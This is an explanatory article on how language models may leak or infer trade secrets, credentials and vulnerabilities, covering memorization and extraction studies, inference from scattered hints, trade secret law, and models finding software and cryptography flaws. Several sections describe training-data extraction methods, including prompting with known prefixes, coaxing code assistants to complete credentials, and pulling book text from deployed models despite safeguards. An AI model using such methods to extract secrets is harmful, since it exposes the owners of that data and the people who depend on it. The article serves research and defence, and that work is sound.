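# Language models leaking or inferring sensitive non-personal information

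## What is the risk, and how can true information be a hazard?

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and some of that text may be true information that someone has good reason to keep secret. The best-known cases involve private individuals' phone numbers, addresses or medical histories. Sensitive non-personal information is true information that people keep secret for reasons other than an individual's privacy, such as a company's unreleased design, a server password, an unfixed software flaw, a military plan or a laboratory's unpublished result. Researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, included the risk of models revealing such information in a 2021 list of harms from language models, but they reported no cases of it.

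These secrets include trade secrets, credentials and vulnerabilities. A trade secret is business information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A credential is a string that gives access to a computer system. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists passwords, tokens and API keys (strings that one program uses to identify itself to another) as examples. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could exploit.

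### Where a secret can sit

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text, its training data, by making it predict what comes next. The model handles text in small pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each piece that could follow the ones before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) ⋯ p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

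Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine these probabilities, to make passages from the training data more probable. This objective does not distinguish public sentences from confidential ones. Sometimes a passage becomes so probable that the model can reproduce it. Researchers call this memorization, and they call it extraction when someone recovers the passage by querying the model. After training, people give the model a context, which may include instructions, a user's messages, and often retrieved documents or the results of other programs. The model continues that context one piece at a time. A secret can therefore be in the parameters or in the context, or the model can infer it from other information when it is in neither.

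### The 2021 entry

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes 21 risks in six areas. One area, information hazards, has three entries. Two concern private data about people, and the third is titled "Risks from leaking or correctly inferring sensitive information". That entry opens with an invented exchange in which a user asks for NASA's biggest ongoing security vulnerability. The paper replaces the model's answer with a bracketed note that the model discloses true classified information inferred from many documents.

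The taxonomy labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". It labels leaks of private data "observed" because a South Korean chatbot, Lee Luda, had already given out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. It labels the risk involving other secrets "anticipated", with a note that its likelihood and circumstances needed further analysis.

That label was fair, since the evidence was thin. An appendix lists support for each risk, and the only reference for this one is a 2020 blog post about GPT-2, a model that OpenAI had released the year before. GPT-2's training data included discussions of code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss software. Weidinger and colleagues reasoned that such threads may describe a security gap, that some gaps stay open despite many replies, and that a model trained on the threads might therefore show a malicious user a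 weakness he would otherwise have missed. The only observation in this argument is that the training data included such discussions. They reported no query that had led a model to reveal a flaw.

The entry's boldest claim is that models might one day triangulate data, combining individually harmless pieces of information to reveal "a military strategy or a business secret". For example, a firm's job advertisements, shipping records and patent filings may each be public but together point to a product that is still secret. The taxonomy excluded risks that its authors expected to depend on capabilities several years away, so they presumably did not regard this one as remote.

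The entry is loosely defined, though. Its examples also include a truthful answer to a question about suicide methods, a severe diagnosis that reaches a patient with no doctor present, and a request to name the members of parliament most likely to take a bribe. The first is harmful advice and involves no secret. The other two are about people, so they fit poorly in the same category as a NASA vulnerability.

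### Why an organisation's secret differs from personal data

When a model reveals someone's address, the harm falls mainly on that person. Leaking an organisation's secret can hurt the organisation, as when a rival learns its manufacturing process, but the worst harm often falls on outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital whose password gets out.

Consent also works differently for non-personal information. A person can consent to the use of their own data and, as Weidinger and colleagues noted, can later withdraw that consent. The owner of a trade secret decides whether to release it, and an employee who knows the secret has no authority to do so. For a software vulnerability, it is hard to say who decides, because the researcher who found it, the company that sells the software and the customers who run it all have some claim.

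Data protection law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, covers information about an identifiable person and gives that person rights over it. It doesn't cover a company's blueprints, but trade secret law does. That protection lapses once the information is generally known, so a single leak can destroy both the secret and the legal right to it. Both EU and US law also allow competitors to discover the same information independently. A model that deduces a trade secret from public sources may therefore cause the secret's owner a serious loss without anyone having broken trade secret law. Official secrecy laws cover military plans, and laws against unauthorised access to computers cover the use of a stolen credential.

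Non-personal secrets can also be harder to detect. Software can often spot a phone number by its form, but an unpublished recipe looks like any other recipe. Methods and measurements developed for personal data may therefore not work for these secrets. This is the main reason to study them separately and to leave personal cases, such as the diagnosis and the bribable politician, to research on privacy.

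### True information as a hazard

The name of the risk area comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). The paper defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

An information hazard, by definition, comes from true information. If a model makes up a password that doesn't work, it hasn't created one. Anyone who wants to show that a model has revealed a secret therefore has to check the output against the facts, because a string that looks like an API key may not be a real one. False output can still do damage, as when an invented merger moves a share price, but that is misinformation and needs different remedies.

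True information can cause harm without malice or error. Suppose an engineer asks a model in good faith how to make a coating more durable, and the model accurately describes a competitor's confidential process. The system worked as designed, but the competitor has still lost its advantage. Bostrom calls this an intellectual property hazard. He uses the term "enemy hazard" for information that strengthens someone who intends harm, such as a leaked military plan.

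Bostrom also sorted hazards by the form in which the information travels, and three of his types apply directly:

- A data hazard comes from specific details. His example is the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Among the secrets of organisations a credential is the plainest case, since it is useless until the last character is right.
- An idea hazard needs no details. The bare idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb may be all that a capable developer needs. In the same way, a firm can gain a lot from learning that a rival has made some process work, even if it learns nothing about how.
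- An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already available. Bostrom's example is a public debate about defence against viral weapons, which tells an adversary where to look.

The GitHub threads belong mostly to the last type. Anyone could read them, so their contents were hardly secret. The effort of finding one unresolved complaint among millions of messages protected the software, and a model that answers questions removes much of that effort. Weidinger and colleagues meant this kind of case when they described information that stays out of reach because a user lacks the tools to search for it. Bostrom's typology explains why this counts as a hazard. It also shows that the case is weaker than the NASA one, since a patient attacker could have found the information without the model.

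### Leak and inference

The title of the 2021 entry names two events with different causes. A model leaks a secret when it reveals one that was in its training data or context, and infers a secret when it works out one that nobody stated to it. NASA's vulnerability in the invented exchange is an inference, because no single document contains it.

Weidinger and colleagues drew this distinction when discussing private data. They wrote that leaks and inferences "differ entirely in their root cause", though they may look the same to the person affected. A leak happens because the model stores text from its training data. The remedy is to remove that text before training or to train with differential privacy, a family of methods that limit how much anyone can learn from the model about any one individual. Neither helps against inference, because there is no record to remove. To address it, they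 suggested preventing a model from making certain types of inference in particular applications.

The argument about causes does not depend on the secret being personal, but the remedies work less well for non-personal secrets. Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about one individual or one record, whereas a company's secret may be spread across hundreds of emails and drafts. Developers can feasibly block a type of inference if they can name it, such as guesses about a user's religion. But "business secrets" is a much vaguer category, and a deduction about a rival's next product looks just like ordinary market analysis.

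It can also be hard to tell whether a model leaked information or inferred it. A correct answer about a confidential project is a leak if a document in the training data described the project, and an inference if none did, so only someone who can search the training data can determine which occurred.

### What became of the entry

*Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a shorter conference version published a year later, no longer has a separate entry for this risk. Its opening paragraph on information hazards still mentions trade secrets, but the rest of the section falls under two headings that begin with "Compromising privacy". The NASA exchange and the GitHub threads are omitted. The triangulation sentence remains almost word for word, but it now ends the evidence on leaking, after the phone numbers and email addresses that GPT-2 reproduced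 and a clause on working API keys from the coding assistant Copilot. This places a forecast about inference among observations of leaks, in an entry classified as observed. The heading on inference includes the word "security", but the text below it discusses only people's sexual orientation, religion, political views and health.

The MIT-led database in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) kept this arrangement. It took the 2022 taxonomy as its starting point and files the loss of confidential intellectual property under "Compromise of privacy". DeepMind's next taxonomy, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), separated privacy infringement from the spread of dangerous information, defined as information that could pose a security threat. A leaked password fits the second category, but a leaked recipe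 fits neither. IBM's risk catalogue has perhaps the clearest division, with *Revealing confidential information risk for AI* (IBM, 2025) under intellectual property and a separate entry for personal information under privacy.

Classifying leaks of trade secrets as "privacy leaks" can mislead people about the evidence. Someone who looks up that term will find experiments with names and phone numbers, and may conclude that researchers have shown that models leak trade secrets too.

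### When disclosure protects people

Weidinger and colleagues qualified their own entry by writing that revealing a secret is not always harmful, because "transparency can also protect against harm". They added that the ethics of secrecy in national security, business and science is contested and depends on the case. They doubted that any simple remedy could avoid creating new forms of censorship or putting useful information out of reach.

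Bostrom gave reasons to be wary of restricting information. Such policies have often served special interests, and officials whose status depends on access to secrets tend to see publication as dangerous. Suppression can also backfire. An adversary who notices an attempt to hide something learns that it is worth having, and the British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright, made it a bestseller. Similarly, a model that answers every question about a weapons programme except one might reveal that the withheld answer is important.

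Suppose a carmaker knows its brakes can fail and keeps the test results secret. The results are true, and releasing them would cost the company a great deal of money, so they are an information hazard for the company. Bostrom allowed for hazards that are relative to one party in this way. A criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is, although the arrest may be a good thing. In the carmaker's case, the secrecy endangers drivers. Any driver who learns of the defect can stop using the car, and hardly anyone can use the knowledge to hurt drivers. EU trade secret law makes an exception in such cases for people who reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. The objection succeeds here, and a developer who trained a model to withhold everything a company had marked confidential would be protecting the company when it is the drivers who need protection.

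Publishing an unpatched software flaw immediately tends to favour attackers, who can exploit it the day they hear of it, while most users cannot repair the program themselves. But if the flaw is kept secret permanently, the vendor is under no pressure and may never fix it. As a compromise, security researchers tell the vendor privately, allow a fixed period for a repair, often ninety days, and then publish. Whether releasing the same information does harm therefore depends on who receives it and when.

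A language model in general use has little control over who receives information or when. It gives much the same answer to an administrator protecting a server and to someone trying to break into it, whether or not the flaw has been repaired. If its developer blocks the subject altogether, the administrator loses that information too. Weidinger and colleagues note that case-by-case ethical analysis can guide the publication of research, but that such "nuance and control may not be possible" when the information comes from a model. The GitHub threads in their example are a difficult middle case, because the flaw is public but still unrepaired despite many complaints to the maintainers. A model that points to the thread helps attackers, but it also helps customers who are deciding whether to keep running the software.

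## Can a model give out secrets from its training data?

The GitHub threads in the 2021 taxonomy are a danger only if a model can reproduce what they contain. A trained model has only its parameters, with no copy of its training data. Experiments from 2018 onwards showed that models still retain some of the text word for word, although many researchers had assumed for years that they would retain almost none. The experiments also showed that models memorize frequently repeated text far more readily than text that occurs once, so a secret is more at risk if it appears many times in the training data.

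### Why models store text word for word

A model learns to predict an ordinary sentence mostly by learning grammar and common knowledge, which also help it predict millions of other sentences. A random string such as an access key follows no wider pattern, so the model can learn to predict it only by storing something specific to that string.

In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) showed that even a small language model can give out a secret from its training data. They added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model had about 600,000 parameters, too few to hold the whole text. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the model supplied the remaining digits. They could still extract a number planted in the same way after compressing the model's parameters to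 a quarter of their original size.

A model can memorize secrets without overfitting, which means predicting its training data much better than new text of the same kind. In these experiments, memorization of a planted number peaked when the model did best on new text, before overfitting set in. Three standard techniques for preventing overfitting also failed to stop extraction. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) note that GPT-2 hardly overfits, since its average error was only about 10% lower on training text than on new text, but they still recovered hundreds of training passages from it. A model can give a few passages an abnormally high probability without much effect on its average error.

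### Measuring memorization

To measure the effect, the 2018 study planted random strings, called canaries, in the training data. It then compared each canary with all the strings that the researchers could have planted instead:

exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank

Here |R| is the number of possible secrets, and the rank is the true secret's position when the model orders them from most to least likely. A nine-digit number has a billion possibilities, so log₂|R| is about 29.9.

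- At rank 1, exposure is about 29.9 bits, the maximum.
- At rank 1,000, it is about 19.9 bits. An attacker who tries candidates in the model's order needs 1,000 guesses, against an average of 500 million without the model.
- At the middle rank, 500 million, it is 1 bit, which is typical of a number that was never in the training data.

In one test, the planted number ranked first out of the billion possible numbers, and the model assigned it about fifteen times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Someone who typed the opening words and accepted the model's first suggestion would still have missed it, because the most probable first digit was 0 and the planted number began with 2. A more systematic search found a planted number of this kind in about 100,000 queries.

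Exposure suits developers testing a training method, because they know the secret and its format. Researchers still use it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies the same formula to codes planted in fine-tuning data (the smaller dataset used to adapt a finished model to a task), because the formula can detect slight memorization even when the generated text shows none.

For text that nobody planted, researchers usually test for extractable memorization. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which a string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given some k-token passage that precedes the string in the training data, continues with exactly that string. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model handles.) This test is generous because it supplies the passage just before the secret, which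 an attacker normally doesn't have. Other researchers therefore call this "discoverable" memorization and use "extractable" only for what someone can obtain without access to the training data.

Producing a training passage does not prove memorization, because a capable model may simply have predicted it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested a model on Wikipedia passages that were in its training data and on comparable passages that were not. With continuations of only ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the first group, while the rate attributable to prediction alone was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. They now reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes such a comparison and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of queries. A long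 random key is practically impossible to predict, so an exact match is strong evidence of memorization, but a model might produce a weak password or an industry's standard temperature setting without having stored it.

### What extraction studies have found

The GPT-2 study was the first to extract training text from a large general-purpose model. Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples, ranked them by several measures of suspiciously high probability and inspected 1,800. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 contained text from the training data. These included 31 passages of source code and 21 random sequences of the kind computers use as identifiers. One 87-character string came from a single document, where it occurred ten times. None of this was secret, because GPT-2's training data came from the public web, which is partly why the researchers chose the model.

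"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" also estimated how often text must be repeated before a model memorizes it. One document in the training data listed many web links, some of them hundreds of times. The largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reproduced every link in the test that appeared at least 33 times and none that appeared 17 times or fewer. The smallest model reproduced none without extra help.

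The 2022 study provided stronger evidence for these patterns. Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-Neo models, which ranged from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, with passages from their own training data. They counted a success only when a model produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

- A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
- The share rose steadily with the number of times a passage occurred in the training data. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, though it did happen.
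- The largest model completed 33% of passages after a 50-token prompt and 65% after 450 tokens.

As a check, researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. It completed about 6% of them, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so better prediction can't explain most of the effect. These percentages don't describe the average web page, because the sample deliberately over-represented repeated text. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and stresses that memorization is uneven.

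Commercial models with safeguards still release stored text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. In their most successful runs on the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% of the book nearly word for word from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. These results show that a deployed model can store and release long passages, but a famous novel is unlike a secret because copies and quotations of it are all over the web.

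### Leaked credentials

Credentials provide the best direct evidence about non-personal secrets, because a researcher can search public code for a key and check whether the service it belongs to accepts it. Reports often don't distinguish between three kinds of string in a model's output: invented strings that look like keys, real keys that no longer work, and real keys that still do.

Weidinger and colleagues' 2022 taxonomy includes a claim that Copilot gave out working API keys. The claim rests on a July 2021 article in Analytics Drift, a technology news site, about an engineer who asked Copilot for secret keys and posted a screenshot with at least four. The article also quotes GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, who replied that the secrets were "almost entirely fictional, synthesized from the training data". The blog post *GitHub Copilot and API Keys* (2021) quotes a more specific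 report from another user, Linus Groh, who said Copilot gave him an Airbnb link with a key that worked, and that stopped working when altered. That was a sensible check, but it is one user's account. Overall, the evidence for working keys was weaker than the taxonomy implied.

Two years later, *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2023) systematically tested six code-completion tools by prompting them to fill in missing credentials. Copilot produced 2,702 strings in a plausible format, and the researchers found 200 of them, about 7%, in public code on GitHub. The others may be inventions, or may come from code that the search didn't reach. Two keys worked, but both were examples from the public documentation of Stripe, a payments company, and protected nothing. Trying a stranger's live key could amount to breaking in, and the researchers tried only types of key meant for testing. Some of the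 200 may therefore be live private keys, but the number is unknown.

*Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of code models, overstates this result. It reports that 2,702 hard-coded credentials were extracted from Copilot, but that figure counts plausible strings, and 200 were traced to real code.

Live keys do occur in text that developers use for training. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers draw on. Leon works at Truffle Security, which makes the scanning software. The scan found 11,908 different credentials that still worked, on 2.76 million pages. About 63% of them appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. The title overstates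 the finding, because Leon scanned a public archive, not the data that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, and did not query any model.

Code models reproduce some real keys, and web archives contain thousands of working ones, many repeated often enough to make memorization likely. None of these studies confirmed that a model had output a live, private key. The keys were already on public pages, where anyone with a scanner could find them, so much of the added risk is what Bostrom would call an attention hazard.

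### The step to trade secrets

None of the studies described here reports a confirmed case of someone extracting a trade secret from a model's training data. The closest example in *The Secret Sharer* is a hypothetical one, in which a model completes a line of mock engineering jargon and so "possibly" reveals an industrial secret. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety, because confirming one would require showing that the output was accurate, that the information was still secret and that it was in the training data. The secret's owner is best placed to confirm the first two but has good reason to keep quiet.

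There are better reasons to think such leaks are rare in models trained on the public web. A company that guards its process well doesn't publish it once, let alone 33 times. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, by planting canaries among billions of training sequences. A canary that occurred once left no measurable trace, and one that occurred 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, far too low for extraction.

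An attacker also faces practical problems. They rarely have the page of text that leads up to the secret in the training data. They can check a password by trying it, but they have no quick way to tell a real formula from one the model invented.

The argument is weaker for a model trained on a company's own files, where a secret may not be rare at all. The GPT-2 study gives the example of an unreleased product's name, which staff may mention constantly in private documents. Small datasets also increase the risk, because training usually passes over them many times. In the 2018 experiments, a nine-digit number that occurred once in 5 megabytes of text reached maximum exposure. The same researchers trained small models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company, and extracted three of the ten credit card and social security numbers they examined. Those numbers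 are personal data, but they came from real corporate email, and the mechanism doesn't depend on whose number it is. A firm that fine-tunes a model on confidential documents and then opens it to customers or contractors runs a real risk of leaking secrets. Training on users' conversations raises a related worry.

Most of these measurements also count only exact or nearly exact matches. That works for passwords, but a model can reveal a manufacturing process in paraphrase. Existing figures could therefore understate the risk to trade secrets, even where they overstate how often models store rare text.

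### Remedies

Developers can remove secrets from the data before training. The makers of SantaCoder, a code model, ran a detection tool over their data and deleted the credentials it found, and later developers built a more accurate detector. This works because many keys have a recognisable form. To protect a confidential recipe, its owner would have to specify what the tool should look for, and may not want to reveal that. Carlini and colleagues tried a more general approach, training two models on separate halves of a dataset and removing sentences on which their predictions disagreed. This missed some secrets, and it fails when the same secret occurs in both halves.

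Removing duplicates from the training data takes little effort and addresses the main cause of memorization. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which models trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorized text as models trained on deduplicated data. The benefit depends on what counts as a duplicate. GPT-2's developers had removed duplicate documents, but the model still memorized strings that recurred within a single page. Removing duplicate documents would also miss a secret key that appears in thousands of otherwise different pages.

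Differential privacy, which limits what a model reveals about any one record, has a precise definition. For datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, a training method A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every set S of possible models, where smaller values of ε and δ give a stronger guarantee. In practice the developer caps each example's influence on the parameters and adds random noise. In the 2018 tests this cut a canary's exposure from 31 bits to between about 1 and 3. The strictest setting raised the model's error on new text from 1.17 to 1.69. A setting so loose that its formal guarantee meant nothing raised the error only to 1.26 and still prevented extraction. Training took 10 to 100 times as long, though, and this was a very small model. The limit to single records also hurts most where memorization is most likely, with secrets that recur across many documents.

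Unlearning means altering a finished model so that it behaves as if certain text had never been in its training data. It appeals to an owner who discovers a leak too late, but its success is hard to verify. Cooper and colleagues point out that failing to extract a passage does not show that the model never stored it. They found book passages that a model had evidently memorized but would produce with a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷, too rarely for sampling to find. Xiong and colleagues describe work in which further fine-tuning made a model more likely to release memorized text, so a passage that seems to be gone may come back.

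Output filters check a model's text before the user receives it. They can block strings formatted like keys, though they also block some harmless examples, and they need a reference copy or a recognisable pattern to catch anything else. The book experiments suggest that safeguards work better on some deployed models than on others. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, while the other three systems released most of the novel.

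Revoking a leaked credential works better than any of these measures. Once the owner cancels a key, every copy becomes useless, including any in a model's parameters, and the model doesn't need to be retrained. Truffle Security worked with the affected services to revoke or replace several thousand of the keys from its scan. The owner of a trade secret has no equivalent remedy. Taking down the page that exposed the secret does not change models already trained on that page, and GPT-2 reproduced material that had since disappeared from the web.

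## Can a model work out a secret that nobody told it?

Keeping a secret out of the training data stops a model from reciting it, but the model may still deduce it. During training, a model can combine hints scattered over many documents. In use, it can combine documents that a person or a search tool puts into its context. A model working as an agent, running programs and acting on the results, can also examine a system directly, for example by reading source code for flaws. The evidence is strongest for direct examination, because in 2026 models found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in software and several in cryptography.

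### Hints scattered through the training data

Treutlein and colleagues (2024) built the best-known test of whether a model can combine scattered hints in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on statements giving the distance or direction from each coded city to known cities. Each distance places the coded city on a circle around a known one. Two circles usually cross at two points, and a third distance determines which point is correct. A few statements are therefore enough to identify City 50337 as Paris, although none of them mentions Paris.

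The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added noise so that the model could not match the distances to figures it had memorized. Each model saw about 5,000 statements per hidden city, each only once. With none of those statements in the context, ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The models did not write any reasoning, so a developer reading their output would have seen only the answer.

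Results on other tasks varied. Models trained on single coin flips learned whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time, a distinction that takes at least 122 flips to establish with 90% confidence. They learned simple functions such as x + 14 from pairs of numbers but struggled with more complex ones, and did poorly when the data mixed two unnamed functions. GPT-4 generally did better than GPT-3.5. Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to be able to infer hidden information in cases that mattered for safety.

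Both models are now several generations old, so 56% is a poor estimate for current ones. The artificial design is a more lasting limitation, because the model could tell from the code name that there was one thing to identify, whereas job advertisements and shipping records that point to an unreleased product have no common label.

Later work extended the finding. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models fine-tuned to take the risky option could then describe themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also use facts from earlier training to interpret later examples. These experiments support the mechanism, but none involved an organisation's real secret.

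### Why deleting the secret is not enough

Filtering removes text that states a secret and leaves the text that implies it. Suppose the odds that a firm has a certain secret project are 1 to 1,000 before anyone looks at the evidence. Ten public hints are each twice as likely to appear if the project exists. If the hints are independent, the odds multiply:

new odds = (1 / 1,000) × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1

Together, the hints make the project about as likely as not, although each hint alone would only have raised the odds to 2 in 1,000. Deleting one hint still leaves a probability of about 34%, and deleting five leaves about 3%. Real hints overlap, so they usually add less than this. But to prevent the inference, a developer would still have to find most of them, and would need to know the secret to recognise them. Even then, a model with a search tool could find the same hints on the web.

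### Harmless facts in combination

Governments worried about such combinations long before language models existed. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they revealed an association or relationship that met the standard for secrecy and that the items did not reveal separately.

The best-known test of the idea came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance reporter with no security clearance, pieced together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works from published literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The US government sued *The Progressive*, the magazine that planned to print it, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the article appeared that November. Morland had made some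 mistakes and published corrections a month later. Readers could already tell from the lawsuit that his account was close enough to the truth to alarm officials.

Something similar happened in December 2026, when US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems. On the same day, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda compared the official documents in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common basis for encryption and digital signatures, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". One of his clues was that the National Security Agency (NSA) had moved its stricter in-house requirements to a footnote and recommended the newer standards in general terms. He took this as a sign that the newer standards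 were sound.

His reading is unconfirmed, and there is an innocent alternative. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the guidance tells operators to remove several methods without calling any of them broken, and that none of those methods is approved for US national security systems.

Valsorda is an expert, but he worked from a handful of public documents that would easily fit into a model's context. GPT-3.5 did fail the city task when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the statements into its context. That failure is weak evidence about current models because they routinely reason in writing, which GPT-3.5 was not allowed to do.

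Testing a model on real secrets is awkward because the researchers have to know the answer and may reveal it by publishing the result. They could use secrets that became public after the model's training ended, such as new products.

Models often guess wrong, which limits the harm from inferred secrets. Someone who reads a model's account of a military plan usually can't check it, and a company that acts on a false deduction may spend years pursuing a product that doesn't exist. But false deductions also do damage. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that cryptocurrencies plunged as investors tried to interpret the encryption warnings and the rumours around them. A firm may also have to reveal its real plans to refute a plausible but false story about them.

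### Is a secret that a model can infer still a trade secret?

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret must not be "readily ascertainable through proper means" by people who could profit from it. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are not improper means under the Act, so a rival is probably allowed to ask a model to deduce a recipe from patents and shipping records.

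The owner may also lose protection against an employee who copied the recipe, but this is less clear. To decide whether information is "readily ascertainable", and so not a trade secret, courts have often looked at the time, effort and money that others would need to work it out. In *Amoco Production Co. v. Laird* (1993), the Indiana Supreme Court protected the location of a possible oil field because finding it independently would have taken a substantial investment. A model that produces the answer in minutes for a few dollars weakens the owner's claim on that test, even against the dishonest employee. The owner's position may be stronger in California, which leaves "readily ascertainable" out of its definition of a trade secret.

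A court should be wary of demonstrations that a model can work out a secret recipe, though. A defendant who already knows the recipe can steer the model towards it, and the model may produce it only because a stolen copy got into its training data. If the model offers twenty candidate recipes, a rival still has to make and test them, and that expense counts in the owner's favour. The recipe probably still qualifies as a trade secret if a model merely lists it among many candidates, but probably not if a model can easily and reliably single it out from public sources.

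### Flaws that models find in software

An agent can find a flaw without hints because the flaw is in the code it reads. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing. It gave about 50 partners access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws (The Hacker News, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*).

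Outsiders can check only part of this. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the public record covers the flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects, but not those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck tracked the open-source findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and, two months later, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

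| Open-source findings | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

Anthropic put the share of genuine flaws at 94.2%. VulnCheck questioned how Anthropic counted duplicates and withdrawn findings. It also noted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports from an Anthropic scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. This is a small sample from one project, and a rejected report may still describe a bug that doesn't affect security. Even so, each report takes up a maintainer's time, and many maintainers are volunteers.

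Fewer than 1% of the findings were marked as fixed. In September, Garrity counted only 2,096 findings listed as reported to a maintainer, out of more than 26,000, so part of the delay arose before maintainers heard about the flaws. VulnCheck linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

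Models have also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects data. In July 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, working largely alone for about 60 hours, found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that the US standards agency NIST was evaluating. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years, according to Birch's *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (2026). The discovery cut the work needed to recover a secret key in HAWK's smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme before anyone depended on it.

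In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make 1024-bit RSA easier to attack. RSA is an older and very widely used method of encryption and signing. One result makes it easier to forge signatures, and the other makes it easier to recover keys. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits and more remain secure, so the results mainly give owners of old systems another reason to replace them.

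Anthropic's November results concern lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. NIST chose lattice schemes for several of its post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. Anthropic shared the results with outside cryptographers on 16 November. Two weeks later, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts, published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

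The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. If n is the size of each structured component and k the number of components, its running time is roughly

n^(poly(k) · log₂ n) = 2^(poly(k) · (log₂ n)²)

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. An exponential attack would have n itself in the exponent, and (log₂ n)² grows far more slowly, so enlarging n adds much less security than cryptographers had believed. But NIST's lattice standards keep n at 256 and become stronger by raising k. For their smallest versions, CIRG put the cost of the attack far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks need. It expected improvements and advised users to choose the highest security level they can support, and to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. The panel also found that other results in the collection strengthened the case for unstructured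 lattices. NIST (2026) remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

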